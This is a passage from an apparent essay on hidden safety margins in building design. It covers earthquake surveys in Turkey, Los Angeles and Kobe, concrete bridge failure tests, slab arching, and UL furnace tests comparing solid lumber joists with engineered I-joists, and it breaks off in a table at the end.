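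The Turkish houses had gone through such a process. *Behaviour of Turkish traditional timber framed houses against earthquakes* reports that those in its study area had experienced severe earthquakes in 1943 and 1967. The houses that had only minor damage or avoided total collapse in 1999 were generally those whose owners still lived there, which suggests that upkeep also mattered. But survivorship is probably not the whole explanation, because modern timber houses in the area also performed very well, even though earlier earthquakes had not weeded out the weak ones.

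The bias matters less to someone deciding whether to live in an old house than to someone copying it. A resident benefits from whatever made the house survive, but a builder who copies it benefits only if the advantage lies in something he reproduces, such as the spacing of the studs, and not in firm ground or careful maintenance.

Surveys can mislead in the opposite direction when nearly all the buildings are new. Gülkan and Langenbach stress that nearly everyone who died in the 2003 earthquake at Bam, in Iran, lived in a building less than 40 years old. But by their figures, Bam had grown from 7,000 people in 1970 to about 90,000, so about nine in ten victims would probably have lived in newer buildings even if old and new ones had been equally dangerous.

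### Fewer and heavier steel frames in Los Angeles

When the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, many of the city's office buildings had welded steel moment frames, which resist sideways forces through rigid joints between beams and columns instead of diagonal braces or solid walls. Engineers expected the beams to absorb energy in a strong earthquake by bending permanently near the joints without breaking. Building codes therefore required only a fraction of the strength needed to prevent permanent bending. Hamburger (2019) writes that by 1988 engineers considered these frames the gold standard for earthquake resistance. Inspectors had found a few fractures after the earthquakes of 1971 and 1989, but nobody understood their significance or publicized them.

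Welded steel moment frames owed part of their reputation to an older kind of building. *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* (Reis and Bonowitz, 2000) gives the fullest account. It was written for SAC, a partnership of engineering bodies and universities funded mainly by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Steel-framed buildings had done well in the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, but these early frames had riveted joints and got much of their stiffness from masonry walls between the columns. Later designers left out the masonry and welded the joints. Earthquake reports still called all these buildings "steel frames", and few welded moment frames had been through strong shaking before 1994.

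The welded frames had also changed. In the early ones, nearly every joint between a beam and a column was rigid, so the members could be small. Later engineers adopted the labour-saving layout that Cohen found in textbooks, which had rigid joints and much heavier members in only a few bays. In the 1980s, personal computers helped them refine these frames to meet the code's requirements with very little wasted steel, but the software did not analyse the joints. In extreme cases, one or two bays on each side of a building resisted the entire earthquake load.

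Throughout, engineers kept the same type of joint, which the code eventually prescribed. Laboratories had tested the joint only on beams up to 24 inches deep and 76 pounds per foot. Many of the fractures at Northridge were in beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot.

Even the smaller joints tested in the laboratory had often broken. In tests from the early 1970s, four of five specimens with a bolted web (the upright middle part of the beam) fractured abruptly, yet the researchers praised the joint's ductility, its ability to deform without breaking. Egor Popov, who led much of this work, later said, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

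After the earthquake, inspectors had to remove wall finishes and fireproofing to see the joints. SAC's researchers compiled results for 155 buildings in which inspectors had checked enough joints to be informative:

| Share of inspected joints with fractures | Buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Up to 10% | 37 |
| 11–20% | 29 |
| 21–50% | 21 |
| More than 50% | 3 |

None of the welded frames collapsed. The list of buildings was not a random sample, because most of it came from a city ordinance that covered commercial buildings in areas where inspectors had already found serious damage. The ordinance left out homes and the downtown towers. Earlier reports had made the damage seem worse, because about two-thirds of the damage inspectors first recorded was welding flaws that researchers now believe predated the earthquake.

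Reis and Bonowitz describe several causes of the damage but do not say how much each one contributed. They discuss welding at length. A welder often sat on top of the beam and had to interrupt each pass at the web, which left defects in the most highly stressed part of the joint. A steel strip left under the weld then hid those defects from inspectors. The usual weld metal, which contractors chose for speed, had little resistance to cracking. Heavier members also increased the strain on the welds, but the evidence for this comes largely from laboratory tests because the survey did not sort damage by member size.

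The evidence on lost redundancy is weaker. An early analysis linked damage in low buildings to floor area per rigid joint, but the link disappeared when researchers had more complete data. They found no useful correlation between redundancy and damage. The evidence is mixed on whether frames of one or two bays broke more often.

However, redundancy only limits what happens after a weld cracks. A floor with 40 equal rigid joints loses about 10% of its resistance if four of them fracture, while a floor with only eight larger joints would lose half. Since no welded frame collapsed, the survey cannot show how much redundancy helps to prevent collapse, and partitions left out of the calculations may have carried some of the load. Code writers did not wait for better evidence, and rules from the late 1990s in effect required 12 to 16 rigid joints in each direction on a typical office floor of 25,000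 square feet.

Northridge is a clear warning for the transmission proposition. Engineers kept the shape of the joint, so a drawing of it would have looked nearly the same throughout, but they changed the size of the members, the number of joints, the weld metal and the strength of the steel.

### Heavy roofs in Kobe

Exactly a year after Northridge, an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan. IISEE, a Japanese earthquake engineering institute, gives the official figures as 6,434 people dead, 3 missing and 104,906 houses completely destroyed. Half of the dead were 65 or older, and more than 90% of the deaths occurred within about 15 minutes. According to the Failure Knowledge Database, direct damage killed about 5,500 people, 77% of them by suffocation or crushing and 9.2% by fire.

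These figures do not divide the dead by type of house. The most useful comparison is a survey of heavily damaged areas cited in a medical article, *What happened to elderly people in the great Hanshin earthquake*. In that survey, 41% of wooden tenement houses were demolished and another 19% were beyond repair, compared with 7% and 9% of reinforced concrete apartment buildings. Many elderly people lived in cheap old wooden houses and slept on the ground floor, which was especially likely to collapse. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *The Great Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake* names the large number of old wooden houses with tiled roofs as a major factor in the disaster.

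Heavy tiles made sense in a city that typhoons often reach, because their weight keeps the wind from lifting the roof. In an earthquake, the same weight pushes sideways on the walls. Lifting a 2-tonne roof takes an upward force of about 20 kN, so a gust that pulls with 15 kN leaves it in place. If an earthquake accelerates that roof sideways at 0.6 times gravity, the walls must resist about 12 kN at the top. A half-tonne roof would push with only 3 kN, but the gust would carry it off unless the builder had fastened it down.

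The survey cannot separate the effect of the roofs from that of age, decay or weak walls. Many of the wooden houses also predated the 1981 building standards. But in Kobe, unlike in Turkey, the concrete buildings did better than the traditional wooden houses, so someone copying a design cannot judge much about its safety in an earthquake from whether it is traditional or concrete.

### Frequent and rare hazards

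Most of these results fit the rule that traditional designs protect people against hazards that builders met often enough to shape those designs. Typhoons reach Kobe far more often than destructive earthquakes do, and the Failure Knowledge Database reports a widespread belief that no large earthquake would strike the region. In the part of Turkey that Gülhan and Güney surveyed, a person could have lived through severe earthquakes in 1943, 1967 and 1999. Welded steel frames had been in wide use for only about 25 years before the Northridge earthquake, too short a time for builders to correct them through experience.

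Frequent hazards shape a design only if builders connect the damage with its cause, but the inspectors at Orta drew the wrong conclusion from fallen plaster. Three earthquakes are also weak evidence for a general rule, particularly since hımış may have spread because it was cheap. A better test would compare one building method across regions with frequent and rare earthquakes, using records of every house built, not just those still standing. If the rule holds, keeping a new design close to convention will help least with rare hazards, which a person writing an objective is also most likely to forget.

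A tradition may not change even when a hazard is present every day, if the injury comes late and to someone else. Builders used asbestos for decades because it resists fire and insulates well. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, often in people who mined, installed or removed it, and the building shows no fault. Lead made paint durable, but children swallowed the flakes and dust years after the painter had left. Builders could see that these materials worked well, but the patients went to doctors. Anyone who copied a well-regarded office building from 1960 would probably have copied its asbestos too.

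## Load and fire tests on whole structures

Surveys after an earthquake show which buildings stayed standing, but not how much reserve strength each had. To measure that, engineers have to load a structure until it breaks, which they can occasionally do when a bridge or building is due for demolition.

### Forty tests on concrete bridges

*Failure tests on concrete bridges* (Bagge, Popescu and Elfgren, 2018) reviews reports of 40 tests to failure on 30 bridges. The earliest was in 1952, on a London footbridge built for the Festival of Britain. A crane piled weights on the deck until the bridge collapsed, at 2.5 times its design load. Part of that excess was the designers' intended factor of safety, and nobody investigated the rest.

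The ratio of tested to calculated capacity is more informative because it excludes most of the intended safety factor. The table gives some of these ratios, worked out from figures in the review. A concrete deck can fail in bending, when its steel stretches and its concrete crushes; in shear, when it slides apart along a diagonal crack; or by punching, when a wheel or a pier pushes a plug of concrete out of the slab.

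| Bridge and year of test | Basis of calculation | Tested ÷ calculated | Actual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baandee, Australia (2002), over a pier | Punching, Australian code | 2.95 | Punching |
| Smedstua, Norway (1996) | Shear, Norwegian code | 2.3 | Bending and shear |
| Kiruna, Sweden (2014), deck slab | Punching, European code | 2.2 | Shear and punching |
| Lennox Branch, USA (1999), unstrengthened span | Bending | 1.4 | Bending |
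| Elk River, USA (1970) | Bending | 1.1 | Bending |
| Casselton, USA (1972) | Bending | 0.95 | Bending |
| Baandee, end span | Shear | 0.87 | Shear |
| Ansan, South Korea (1987) | Design code | 0.72 | Bending |
| Batavia, USA (1991) | Shear and punching, American code | About 0.6 | Shear and punching |

Most of the bridges in the review were stronger than calculated, some by a wide margin. At Smedstua, engineers filled a container on the deck with 8,140 kN of gravel, about 830 tonnes, and the bridge held. It collapsed only after they began removing the counterweights that held down its ends.

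The ratio depends strongly on the method of calculation. For the Baandee end span, it was 2.4 with the simplest analysis of bending, which assumes a bridge can carry no more load once its most highly stressed section yields. It was 1.04 with a method that assumes yielded sections keep carrying their load while others take on more, and 0.99 with a detailed computer simulation. Much of the apparent reserve therefore came from an approximation in the simplest method. The span failed in shear, which none of the three analyses considered.

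In about 28% of the tests, the structure failed in a way nobody had predicted, mainly in shear instead of bending. A deck that fails in bending usually gives warning, because it cracks and sags while the steel stretches. Shear and punching failures can be sudden, and the slab at Kiruna failed without warning.

Reserve strength can cause a structure to fail without warning. Suppose engineers calculate that a slab will fail in bending at 1,000 kN and in shear at 1,500 kN. If hidden reserves raise its real bending strength to 2,000 kN, the slab will carry 50% more load than they expected, then fail suddenly in shear.

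The figure of 28% is approximate because Bagge and colleagues assumed that engineers expected a bending failure whenever their report discussed only bending. They blame most of the surprises on test teams who gave too little attention to shear, and only some on faulty formulas. At one of two bridges tested at Stora Höga in Sweden, for example, nobody had checked the strength of the end wall, and a girder punched into it.

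The tests are not a fair sample of bridges either. Several teams sawed a strip out of the deck to make it easier to break, so the concrete alongside no longer helped carry the load. The reviewers also say the loading equipment could not reach the full strength of six bridges. The count leaves these out, so some of the strongest bridges are missing. One of the six, a small railway bridge at Lautajokk in Sweden, had already gone through six million cycles of service load with only minor cracks.

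In *Bridge Testing*, Bakht and Jaeger (1990) considered steel trusses as well as concrete decks on girders. They reported that most bridges are stronger than the usual calculations indicate, but warned that some are weaker. They also wrote that a bridge's behavior is sometimes so deceptive that only a field test can explain it.

The Batavia Bridge shows that a structure weaker than calculated may still be safe. Frost, corrosion and a chemical reaction in the concrete had badly damaged the slab beside the traffic lane, where the failure began. The American code's formula did not properly account for this damage and overestimated the strength by more than 65%, but the bridge still carried the equivalent of 22 of the trucks that American codes use for design.

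### A Dutch bridge and the beams cut from it

Dutch engineers need to know how far they can rely on such reserves. Newer codes assume heavier traffic and lower shear strength in concrete than designers did in the 1960s, so many existing slab bridges no longer meet the requirements when engineers calculate their strength. Lantsoght, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Ruytenschildt Bridge*, describe an August 2014 test on a five-span slab bridge from 1962 that calculations had indicated could fail in shear.

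The first span carried 3,049 kN, about 310 tonnes, before the engineers ran out of counterweight. They ordered more, and two days later the second span failed in bending at 3,991 kN. (Bagge and colleagues count the bridge among those whose full strength nobody reached, perhaps because the steel yielded but the concrete did not crush.)

The researchers then sawed three beams out of the deck and tested them in the laboratory. Some of the beams did fail in shear, at loads averaging 1.2 times what the European code predicts. The same concrete and steel behaved differently in a narrow beam than in a wide slab. This comparison is unusually helpful because most laboratory beams differ from real bridges in their materials as well as their surroundings.

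More recently, researchers at the same university made full-size replicas of parts of a common type of Dutch girder bridge, of which there are more than two thousand. By early 2023, they had loaded almost half of the 32 replicas to collapse. TU Delft's *Dutch bridges are stronger than assumed* reported at that point that the strength was about twice the calculated value "in the most extreme cases", but it gave no average. The replicas were also new, so they had none of the wear of bridges that have carried trucks for decades.

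### More and better material than the drawings promise

Some reserve strength comes simply from what a calculation leaves out or underestimates. At Lethbridge in Canada, engineers found in 1984 that a bridge's slab was 43% thicker than its drawings specified. A calculation from the drawings that ignored the raised kerbs gave only 40% of the tested strength. Using the real dimensions and including the kerbs raised this to 52%. Replacing the steel's yield strength with its breaking strength then raised it to 95%.

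Concrete can also grow stronger with age. *Assessment of the Strengthening of an RC Railway Bridge with CFRP* (2014) describes a test on a 1955 railway bridge at Örnsköldsvik in Sweden. Nearly all of the concrete was expected to reach 31 MPa, based on its specified grade, but samples drilled half a century later averaged 68.5 MPa. Part of this gap is the ordinary difference between a guaranteed minimum and an average. The rest arose because the cement was coarse, and its grains kept reacting with water long after the standard 28-day strength test.

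The engineers wanted to study shear, so they added carbon-fibre bars to prevent an ordinary bending failure. The bridge failed at 11.7 meganewtons, about 1,200 tonnes. Calculations using the measured concrete strength predicted failure at between 31% and 78% of that load, depending on the code and its assumptions.

Someone who copies these bridges from their drawings will get neither the extra thickness nor the coarse cement. Variations in workmanship can also reduce strength. A strip cut from a Swiss bridge over the Glatt failed at 92% of the calculated load, partly because a cable was misplaced.

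### Arching in a restrained slab

In the 1950s A. J. Ockleston, a professor of engineering, loaded the floors of an old dental hospital in Johannesburg until they collapsed. The slabs contained very little reinforcement, yet they carried at least three times the calculated load. In *Arching Action In Reinforced Concrete Slabs*, Ockleston (1958) says he could not satisfactorily explain their strength until he had re-examined the results and made further experiments.

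A loaded slab cracks along its underside in the middle and along its top near the edges. The two halves then tilt like planks propped against each other and push outwards. If the surrounding floor resists, the halves jam and the slab acts as a very flat arch, with the compressive force running from the bottom of the slab at one edge up to the top in the middle and down to the bottom at the other edge.

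Consider a strip of slab 1 m wide and 150 mm thick that spans 3 m between immovable edges. Suppose the concrete presses together over a depth of 30 mm at the middle and at each edge, with a stress of 20 MPa. The thrust *T* is then 600 kN. Its line rises by *r* = 120 mm, the distance between the centres of the upper and lower contact zones. Over a span *L*, the arch carries an evenly spread load of

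*w* = 8*Tr*/*L*² = 8 × 600 × 0.12/9 = 64 kN per square metre.

If the strip has 250 square millimetres of steel that yields at 300 MPa, the steel can pull with 75 kN. This gives a bending strength of roughly 75 × 0.12 = 9 kN·m at the middle and at each edge. In bending, the strip can therefore carry 16 × 9/9 = 16 kN per square metre, a quarter of what it carries as an arch.

The arch needs very firm edges. Each half is √(1,500² + 120²) = 1,504.8 mm long, measured along the line of thrust. If both edges move outwards by 4 mm, the rise falls to 49 mm and the arch carries only 26 kN per square metre. If they move by 5 mm, the two halves are too short to span the gap, and the arch drops through. (The calculation leaves out the shortening of the concrete under pressure, which weakens the arch further.)

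Someone who copies the whole floor will usually reproduce this protection unknowingly, because the neighbouring panels hold the edges. A single panel copied with the same thickness and reinforcement, but rested on sliding supports, will lose at least three-quarters of the strength in this example. Even in the original building, a corner panel's edges are easier to push apart because it has neighbours on only two sides.

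### Floors that hang from their reinforcement

If a slab sags so far that the arch disappears, its reinforcement can carry the load like the net of a hammock. For a sag *δ* and a steel force *T*,

*w* = 8*Tδ*/*L*².

With the same 75 kN of steel force and a sag of 0.3 m, the example strip carries 8 × 75 × 0.3/9 = 20 kN per square metre, more than it could in bending. Engineers call this tensile membrane action. A single strip needs anchors at its ends, but a slab supported along all four sides can provide its own. The middle hangs in tension, and a ring of concrete around the outside resists the inward pull in compression.

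A floor that sags beyond repair in a fire can still keep people on other storeys alive. To study this, the Building Research Establishment and British Steel lit fires in 1995 and 1996 in an eight-storey steel-framed building inside a former airship hangar at Cardington, England. Sandbags represented the weight of an occupied office, and most of the floor beams had no fireproofing.

Steel at 800 °C keeps only about a tenth of its normal strength, so a calculation for a single unprotected beam predicts failure well before a severe fire burns out. In the hottest test, beams passed 1,100 °C and the floor sagged by about 0.6 m but did not collapse, because the slab and its steel mesh had taken over much of the beams' load. Columns had much less alternative support. In one test, the engineers left the tops of some columns unprotected, and the heated steel shortened by about 180 mm.

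The drawings show the mesh, but its usual purpose there is to control cracking. Someone who copies the design keeps part of the protection by keeping the mesh, but may choose a lighter one if they consider the cracks unimportant. The type of steel also matters, because a sag of 0.3 m in the example stretches the steel by about 2.7%, and some common meshes may snap before that. Builders also have to overlap neighbouring sheets of mesh properly, or the sheets will pull apart. None of these differences is visible once the concrete has set.

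### Help from neighbours, supports and partitions

Designers often calculate each member as though it carried its load alone, but in a real bridge the deck passes part of a truck's weight to neighboring girders. *Bridge Reliability Evaluation Using Load Tests* (1988) reports that measured forces in bridge members were consistently lower than calculated, and attributes this to load sharing and redundancy.

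In about 95% of laboratory tests on slabs at Delft, the shear strength was at least 1.466 times what the formula for beams predicted, mainly because the load spread sideways. Lantsoght and colleagues did not apply that factor directly to the Ruytenschildt Bridge because the tests had used straight slabs, whereas the bridge's supports crossed its deck at an angle, which concentrates stress in one corner.

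Copying the whole deck and its connections preserves load sharing, but copying only one girder from the design does not. The connections also have to be strong enough. The deck tested at Nanping in China consisted of separate concrete channels bolted together. The bolts could not transfer all the forces, and some channels sagged much more than others.

Supports can add strength in a similar way. When a girder sags, its ends rotate and its underside tends to slide outwards. Stiff or rusted bearings resist this by friction. If each end of a 15 m girder presses down with 500 kN and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the inward force can reach 250 kN. Acting 0.5 m below the middle of the girder's depth, this force reduces the bending moment by 125 kN·m. The total load of 1,000 kN, spread evenly, would cause a moment of 1,000 × 15/8 = 1,875 kN·m at midspan, so friction offsets about 7% of the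 moment there.

Researchers have found it hard to tell how much restraint a real support provides. Computer models of two Korean bridges matched the tests only after analysts added restraint at the supports. At the Barr Creek bridge in Australia, by contrast, engineers thought that the end supports kept the slab from rotating, but it was already free to rotate. When they cut the steel that should have prevented this, the bridge behaved as before.

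Someone copying the bridge's design cannot reproduce friction that came from decades of rust and dirt. The original bridge may also lose this friction if a maintenance crew cleans or replaces the bearings. The crew would have no reason to think this weakened the bridge, since the drawings show working bearings.

Partitions may carry load in buildings whose designers treated them only as weight. Mehrdad Sasani, a structural engineer at Northeastern University, has studied how buildings awaiting demolition respond when columns are removed with explosives. At the six-storey Hotel San Diego, demolition crews destroyed two neighbouring outer columns at once, and the structure above sank only about 6 mm. Sasani attributed this to the concrete frame acting together with the walls inside it.

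An architect's plan shows where such walls stand, but not that the building may need them after it loses a column. Someone who copies the design but replaces the masonry with plasterboard can keep the same layout and lose most of this protection. The original owner can also lose most of it by opening up the ground floor for a restaurant.

### Spending a reserve after its discovery

Once engineers understand a reserve well enough to calculate it, they can rely on it and use less material. Engineers in Ontario did this with arching. Tests had shown that concrete decks between bridge girders could carry far heavier wheel loads than bending calculations suggested. In its 1979 bridge code, the province let designers of ordinary decks skip those calculations and provide a small, fixed amount of steel, 0.3% of the concrete section in each direction at the top and bottom.

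The code also set conditions, including limits on girder spacing and requirements for stiff edges. Because these conditions specified what arching in the slab requires, designers no longer had to copy older decks to get it. Canadian engineers later built decks without internal reinforcement, in which steel straps beneath the slab tie the girders together and provide the restraint that arching needs.

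After the Cardington fire tests, Colin Bailey and others developed a design method that assumes each floor panel will act as a slab hanging from its mesh in a severe fire. Designers can leave the beams inside the panel without fire protection, provided they protect the columns and the beams around the panel's edges.

There are good reasons to use up reserves in this way. Less steel and fireproofing makes a building cheaper, and a deck with less reinforcement has less steel to rust when road salt soaks in. Better calculation also prevents owners from scrapping sound structures. The road authority closed the Niobrara River Bridge in Nebraska in 1972 because an assessment had found it too weak. When engineers tested it twenty years later, part of it carried more than ten times the assessed capacity, even though the concrete had severely deteriorated.

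A known reserve of strength can also be safer than an unknown one. A designer who knows that a floor's reserve comes from arching, which depends on stiff edges, can warn a later architect not to cut a stairwell beside it.

As with the boiler code's lower factor, the reserve may also have covered other hazards. Suppose a slab needs a strength of 100 units and has 300. If some unforeseen form of decay took 40% of its strength, it would still have 180. If designers discover the reserve and trim later slabs to 150, the same decay would leave them with only 90, which is too little.

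Several of the bridge tests suggest that reserves of strength cover damage. On one span of the Paint Creek Bridge in Ohio, researchers removed the concrete overlay and cut some of the prestressing strands to imitate corrosion. The damaged span failed at 2,671 kN, and an intact neighbouring span failed at 2,686 kN. The researchers had calculated a difference of about 9%, but the actual difference was less than 1%. The test compared only two spans, and damage to other strands might have had a greater effect.

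Testing a new design to failure does not fully show whether it is as safe as an established one, because engineers choose the loads and usually test for only a few weeks. The Cardington fire tests could show that a floor survives a fire without fireproofing on its beams, but not how it would behave after decades of leaks and alterations. Such a test establishes that the structure has enough reserve strength for the hazard tested, but designers still have to judge how much of that reserve to leave for other hazards.

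Two groups of engineers can also use up related reserves of strength without knowing it. In the example slab, halving the reinforcement reduces the bending strength from 16 to 8 kN per square metre but leaves the arching strength almost unchanged at 64, so an engineer who relies on arching can justify using less steel. However, it also halves the load that the slab can carry by hanging from its reinforcement, from 20 to 10 kN per square metre at the same sag. If fire engineers have left the beams without fire protection because they assumed the slab can hang, they need the steel that appears surplus in the arching calculation.

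## Furnace tests of old and new floor joists

When American builders began to replace solid floor joists with engineered ones, they kept the required strength and stiffness but left out wood that wasn't needed for either. Laboratories have since burned both kinds of joist in the same furnace, and these tests are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on unwritten protections.

### Stiffness with less wood

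The traditional joist is a plank of dimensional lumber, which is wood cut to standard sizes. A "2x10" is nominally 2 inches thick and 10 inches deep, but it measures about 1.5 by 9¼ inches after drying and planing. An engineered I-joist has a cross-section like a capital I, with solid wood strips called flanges along the top and bottom and a thin upright panel, the web, connecting them.

When a joist bends, the wood near its top and bottom does most of the work. For a given kind of wood, stiffness is proportional to a quantity *I*, found by multiplying each part of the cross-section by the square of its distance from the middle and adding up the results. For a plank of thickness *b* and depth *d*,

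*I* = *bd*³/12,

so a 2x10 has 1.5 × 9.125³/12 = 95 (in inches to the fourth power). Now take an I-joist 11⅞ inches deep, with flanges 2.5 inches wide and 1.5 inches deep. Each flange has an area of 3.75 square inches, centred 5.19 inches from the middle. The two flanges alone give about

2 × 3.75 × 5.19² = 202,

more than twice the figure for the 2x10, although the whole I-joist contains about a fifth less wood.

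*Fire Resistance of Floor Framing Members* (Zelinka, Bourne and colleagues, 2024) adds that manufacturers put high-quality wood in the flanges of I-joists, where the stress is greatest, and cheaper material in the web. Builders adopted I-joists widely in the 1980s. An optimizer set to minimise wood for a given strength and stiffness would also remove material from the middle.

### The 2008 tests

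Firefighters' groups were raising concerns about I-joists in the 1980s. In 2008 the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) measured the difference between old and new joists in furnace tests. *Structural Stability of Engineered Lumber in Fire Conditions*, a page from UL's fire research institute (FSRI), reports that the results largely matched what the fire service knew or suspected. Some firefighters therefore knew about a protection in the old floors that the designers had no need to write down.

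*Fire Service Collapse Hazard Floor Furnace Experiments* (Kerber, Samuels and colleagues, 2012) summarises the tests. UL laid each floor over a gas furnace and raised the temperature along a standard curve, which reaches 538 °C after five minutes and 704 °C after ten. Each floor carried 40 pounds per square foot along two edges, the minimum design load for American homes. Two 300-pound mannequins near the middle represented firefighters. The table gives the time to collapse in minutes and seconds.

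| Ceiling under the joists | 2x10 floor | I-joist floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18:45 | 6:03 |
| Half-inch gypsum board | 44:45 | 26:45 |
| Three-quarter-inch plaster | 79:45 | Not tested |

Without a ceiling, the I-joist floor lasted about a third as long as the 2x10 floor. But the I-joists were also spaced 24 inches apart instead of 16, so each supported 50% more floor than each 2x10. The floor coverings differed too, with a single panel deck and carpet over the I-joists and two layers of boards over the 2x10s.

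With a layer of gypsum board underneath, the ordinary lining of American walls and ceilings, the I-joist floor lasted eight minutes longer than the bare 2x10 floor. Once people recognise a lost protection, they can sometimes replace it with something simple and keep the more efficient design.

### How long a joist takes to burn through

Burning wood turns to char, which has almost no strength. Zelinka and colleagues give the rate at which solid wood chars as 0.6 mm a minute, or about 1/40 inch. Fire attacks a joist from both sides, so each side has to burn through only half the thickness:

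- 2x10: (1.5/2) ÷ (1/40) = 30 minutes
- I-joist with a ⅜-inch web: (0.375/2) ÷ (1/40) = 7.5 minutes

Both floors collapsed sooner than this because a joist breaks as soon as the remaining wood is too weak for its load, and heat weakens wood before charring it. But the calculation predicts that the solid joist will last four times as long, which is not far from the measured ratio of about three.

Kodur, Stein and colleagues (2011) confirmed the explanation by filming joists as they burned, in *Fire Resistance Tests on Wood and Composite Wood Beams*. They tested fourteen joists individually, including five 2x10s and three I-joists, so their spacing could not affect the results. The 2x10s outperformed the I-joists, which failed when the web burned out. The bottom flange was still mostly unburnt, but without the web it could no longer help carry the load. The journal article on these tests, *Comparative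 fire performance of traditional lumber and engineered wood joists*, reports that an I-joist with a coating that swells in heat performed about as well as solid lumber.

The wood in the middle of a solid joist thus adds little strength in normal use, but it helps the joist hold up much longer in a fire. This is good evidence that ordinary designs contain unwritten protections, but not that builders added them in response to past fires.

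Dimensional lumber had a smaller advantage in more realistic fires. Kerber, Backstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Full-Scale Floor System Field and Laboratory Fire Experiments*, burned ten simulated basements at a fire training facility. On average, floors of dimensional lumber collapsed after 11 minutes 57 seconds and engineered floors after 7 minutes. The engineered group included trusses and steel joists as well as I-joists.

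### A floor from 1940

UL's second series of furnace tests, which Kerber and colleagues published in 2012, included three floors under 100% of their design load. All three had joists 24 inches apart, the same type of deck, and no ceiling. One used 2x8 joists salvaged from an Ohio house built around 1940.

| | I-joist | New 2x10 | Reclaimed 2x8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness (web or plank) | 0.375 in | 1.5 in | 1.75 in |
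| Depth | 11.875 in | 9.125 in | 7.56 in |
| Density | Not given | 32.5 lb/ft³ | 36.9 lb/ft³ |
| Moisture content | Not given | 15.75% | 9.0% |
| Design load | 75.9 lb/ft² | 59.7 lb/ft² | 42.3 lb/ft² |
| Sag after loading | 0.23 in | 0.19 in | 0.09 in |
| Collapse | 2:20 | 7:04 | 18:05 |

The new 2x10 floor again lasted about three times as long as the I-joist floor, although the spacing and deck were now the same. But the I-joists carried 27% more load, because "full load" depends on the strength designers assume for each joist. They would have lasted longer under the same load as the 2x10s.

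More surprisingly, the old 2x8s lasted eleven minutes longer than the new 2x10s, even though both are "dimensional lumber" and the old joists had about 3% less wood in cross-section. Kerber and colleagues concluded that the fire performance of dimensional lumber may have changed over time and called for research into how newer methods of growing timber affect it.

### What could explain the eleven minutes

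UL tested only one floor of each kind, but *Replicate Fire Endurance Tests of an Unprotected Wood Joist Floor Assembly*, by White, Schaffer and Woeste, makes it unlikely that the gap was due to chance. In 1981 they burned five 2x10 floors under a load of 79.2 pounds per square foot, and the first joist in each broke after 5.5 to 7.5 minutes, with an average of 6.5. That variation is too small to explain the gap between 7 and 18 minutes. All their joists came from one lumberyard, however, so lumber from different sources may vary more.

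Their result also casts doubt on a recent decline, because lumber bought around 1981 did about as badly as UL's new lumber thirty years later. If joists got worse, most of the change probably came before 1981. But two 1974 Factory Mutual tests listed by Kerber and colleagues lasted 12:06 and 13:34 with 2x10s at UL's spacing and about UL's load. Results for nominally similar floors can therefore differ by a factor of two between laboratories, which makes any decline hard to date.

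The old joists' extra thickness explains very little. At the standard charring rate, a new 2x10 loses about a quarter of its bending strength in seven minutes through loss of wood alone. The old 2x8 would lose the same share about one minute later. (Kerber and colleagues also give a smaller size for the old joist, 1⅝ by 7½ inches, which would reduce even this advantage.)

A better explanation is that the old wood was stronger than UL assumed. Nobody knew its grade, so UL calculated its design load with the properties of the modern lumber. The sag after loading provides a rough check. For equal spans and equally stiff wood, sag is proportional to the load divided by *I*:

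- New 2x10: 59.7/95 = 0.63
- Old 2x8: 42.3/63 = 0.67

The old floor should therefore have sagged about 7% more than the new one, but it sagged less than half as much. This suggests the old wood was more than twice as stiff, and stiffer wood tends to be stronger. The inference is uncertain because both floors sagged less than a simple beam calculation predicts.

If the old joists were much stronger than UL assumed, their "full" load was light for them. White and colleagues also burned five modern floors under only 11.35 pounds per square foot, close to the average they cite for furniture and people in homes. On average, the first joist broke after 17.9 minutes, almost as long as the old floor lasted.

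The old floor may also have faced a milder fire. The new 2x10 floor caught fire after about two minutes and pushed the furnace above the standard temperature curve. Just before that floor collapsed, instruments on the joists measured about 890 °C. During the old floor's test, the furnace temperature stayed close to the curve, and after eight and a half minutes an observer noted that the floor was not burning and that oxygen seemed low. Kerber and colleagues do not explain why the old floor was so slow to ignite. The cause may have been a property of the wood or a lack of air in the furnace.

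Other differences are harder to assess. The old joists were denser, which would have helped them because denser wood generally chars more slowly. They were also drier, which makes wood stronger but lets it char faster. They came from a house that had stood for about seventy years, so, like the old Turkish houses, they may have been better than most of their time.

The test therefore shows that two floors with the same type of joist can behave very differently in a fire, but it is weak evidence that joists in general were better in 1940. UL could have tested this more directly by breaking some of the salvaged joists at room temperature to measure their strength, then loading each floor to the same fraction of its strength.

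### A warning that depended on strong joists

Firefighters often strike a floor with a tool to feel whether it is soft before they walk on it. This works only if the deck weakens before the joists do. In the old floor, flames came through the deck at 15:45, more than two minutes before the collapse. In the new 2x10 and I-joist floors, the joists failed while the deck was still solid, so a firefighter who struck it would have felt nothing wrong.

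FSRI's *Improving Fire Safety by Understanding the Fire Performance of Engineered Floor Systems* concludes from the whole project that no sign reliably warns of a collapse, including sag, heat on the floor above and thermal camera readings. A change in the joists can therefore make an existing safety habit unreliable.

### The 2x10 as a legal benchmark

The 2012 International Residential Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt for houses, required builders to cover the underside of most floors that did not already need a fire rating. They could use half-inch gypsum board, a ⅝-inch wood panel or something equivalent. The code exempted floors above sprinklers and above some crawl spaces, and areas of up to 80 square feet per storey.

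It also exempted floors of dimensional lumber nominally 2x10 or larger, along with other approved floors "demonstrating equivalent fire performance", so the traditional joist became the standard for judging its replacements. The rule moved from section R501.3 to R302.13 in the 2015 edition. According to Zelinka and colleagues, the 2021 edition has the same protective layers and 2x10 exemption.

Kerber and colleagues objected that even 18 minutes falls within the time when firefighters may be inside. In one national analysis they cite, crews usually arrived within 8 minutes of the call, and a fire may burn for some time before anyone calls. They also questioned whether nominal size adequately describes a joist's performance. The old 2x8s lasted longest of the three fully loaded floors but are too small for the exemption, while the new 2x10s qualify. The exemption was based on firefighters'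 view that the older lumber was acceptably safe, but it covers any lumber of the right nominal size.

It is also unclear how long an "equivalent" floor has to last:

| Standard | Load | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UL's 2x10 floor, 2008 | Light | 18:45 |
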